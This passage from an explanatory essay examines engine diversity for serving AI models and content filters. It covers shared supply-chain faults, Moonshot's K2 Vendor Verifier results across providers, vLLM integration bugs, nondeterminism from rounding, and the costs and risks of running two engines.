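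Some of these shared layers are easy to find in an installer's records, but copied code isn't. Build tools are even less visible, because they never run on the operator's machine. LiteLLM's users could be harmed by the compromise of Trivy without installing it. If the developers of two engines use the same build service and security scanner, an attacker who compromises the scanner may be able to steal the publishing keys for both. An operator would have to read each project's build files to discover that they share these tools, and few people do that before choosing an engine.

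The benefit of switching engines depends on where the shared faults are. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, with a tenth of those misses due to shared faults and the rest independent. Both filters then miss the same 1,081 of every million harmful requests. Moving one filter to another engine reduces this to about 590 if half of the shared misses come from faults in the engine, but only to about 980 if a tenth do.

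### Comparing answers to find faults

Running different software can also help detect faults, even when failures aren't independent. An operator can run the same model on two engines and investigate when the outputs differ, which can reveal a fault that produces no error message. A fault that both engines share will go undetected, though, because both will give the same wrong answer.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses this method to check other companies that host its open-weight model Kimi K2. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It focuses on tool calls, in which the model uses another program to do something, such as search the web. One score measures whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's, and another measures how many of the calls have the required format.

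The results for one version of K2 on November 15, 2025, included these:

| Where the model ran | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 1,269 | 73% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
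| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Six of the 14 outside deployments, including both open-source engines, produced between 72% and 76% of their calls in the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains the likely reason. Moonshot's own service restricts the model to the tools offered in the current request. vLLM lacked this restriction, so the model sometimes called a tool from earlier in the conversation that was no longer available. SGLang's similar score suggests that it lacked the restriction too. If so, switching from one engine to the other would not have prevented these invalid calls.

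The comparison had earlier exposed worse problems. When an engineer first ran the test on vLLM, it produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three faults where the model's files and the engine met:

- For security reasons, vLLM ignored a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's reply. The model often continued the user's text instead of answering.
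- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the model's template then inserted the list's computer code into the prompt.
- vLLM discarded otherwise good tool calls if their labels differed slightly from the official format.

After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Nothing was wrong with the weights, and two of the three faults damaged the prompt before it reached the model.

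Moonshot has since expanded the test. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between providers are widespread, and that many early complaints came from people using the wrong sampling settings. The new version has six checks, including long mathematics problems meant to expose cache faults that don't show up in short answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a provider can't easily repeat it after every small change.

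Public tests may also make providers more alike. Knight and Leveson gave each program different acceptance tests because a common set could have removed the faults that the programs shared. If every provider repairs its service until it passes Moonshot's checks, the services will improve, but the remaining faults will be ones those checks miss, so they may overlap more.

### Why correct programs disagree

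When Moonshot repeatedly tested its own service against itself, agreement on when to call a tool averaged only 84% for the version in the table and 76% for another version, K2 Thinking. The company attributes the disagreement to the model's randomness and therefore accepts scores above 80% and 73%, respectively.

These margins can hide real faults. Suppose a provider of K2 Thinking would normally score 76%, but a bug makes it lose 7% of its tool calls at random. Its score falls to about 73.2%, which still passes.

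Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not the differences in rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 again and still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different engines and chips add numbers in different orders, so their token scores differ slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ as well.

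Knight and Leveson faced a much simpler version of the problem of telling harmless differences from failures. In an earlier experiment, correct programs had seemed to fail because they did their calculations in a different order, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers a function for comparing numbers that ignored tiny differences. Text is harder to compare than numbers because two correct sentences can differ in every word.

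Content filters are easier to compare because their answers are short. Suppose a company runs the same filter on two engines, which normally disagree on 0.2% of requests. It sends 10,000 requests a day to both and expects about 20 disagreements, give or take 4 or 5. If a bug on one engine starts to reverse 1% of verdicts, the number of disagreements will rise to about 120, and the company will notice on the first day. If the filter checks a million requests a day, the comparison adds only 1% to the computation it requires.

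### What diversity costs

Writing a program several times is expensive, and coordinating the teams adds to the cost. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 and used different processors instead. Keeping the teams apart would have limited the communication between software and system engineers that Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

AI operators can avoid much of this cost because several serving engines already exist. Regehr makes the same point about C compilers, of which there are dozens. Language models have also made new versions much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with using them for this. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share the same flaws, such as insecure use of pickle.

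The operator still has to configure, test and patch two engines. Running two copies of the same engine under different conditions would take less work. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran identical software on two loosely connected machines. The second machine survived 82% of the software failures on the first, because many bugs depended on what else the machine was doing at the time. Running two copies could therefore help with a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes, but not with malware or a bug that the request itself triggers.

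A second engine can increase the risk of theft if both machines hold the same keys, because an attacker then needs to get into only one of them. Suppose each engine has an independent 1% chance per year of a malicious release that reaches the company. If both filters run on one engine, there is a 1% chance that the attacker controls both. If they run on different engines, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that the attacker gets into at least one rises to almost 2%.
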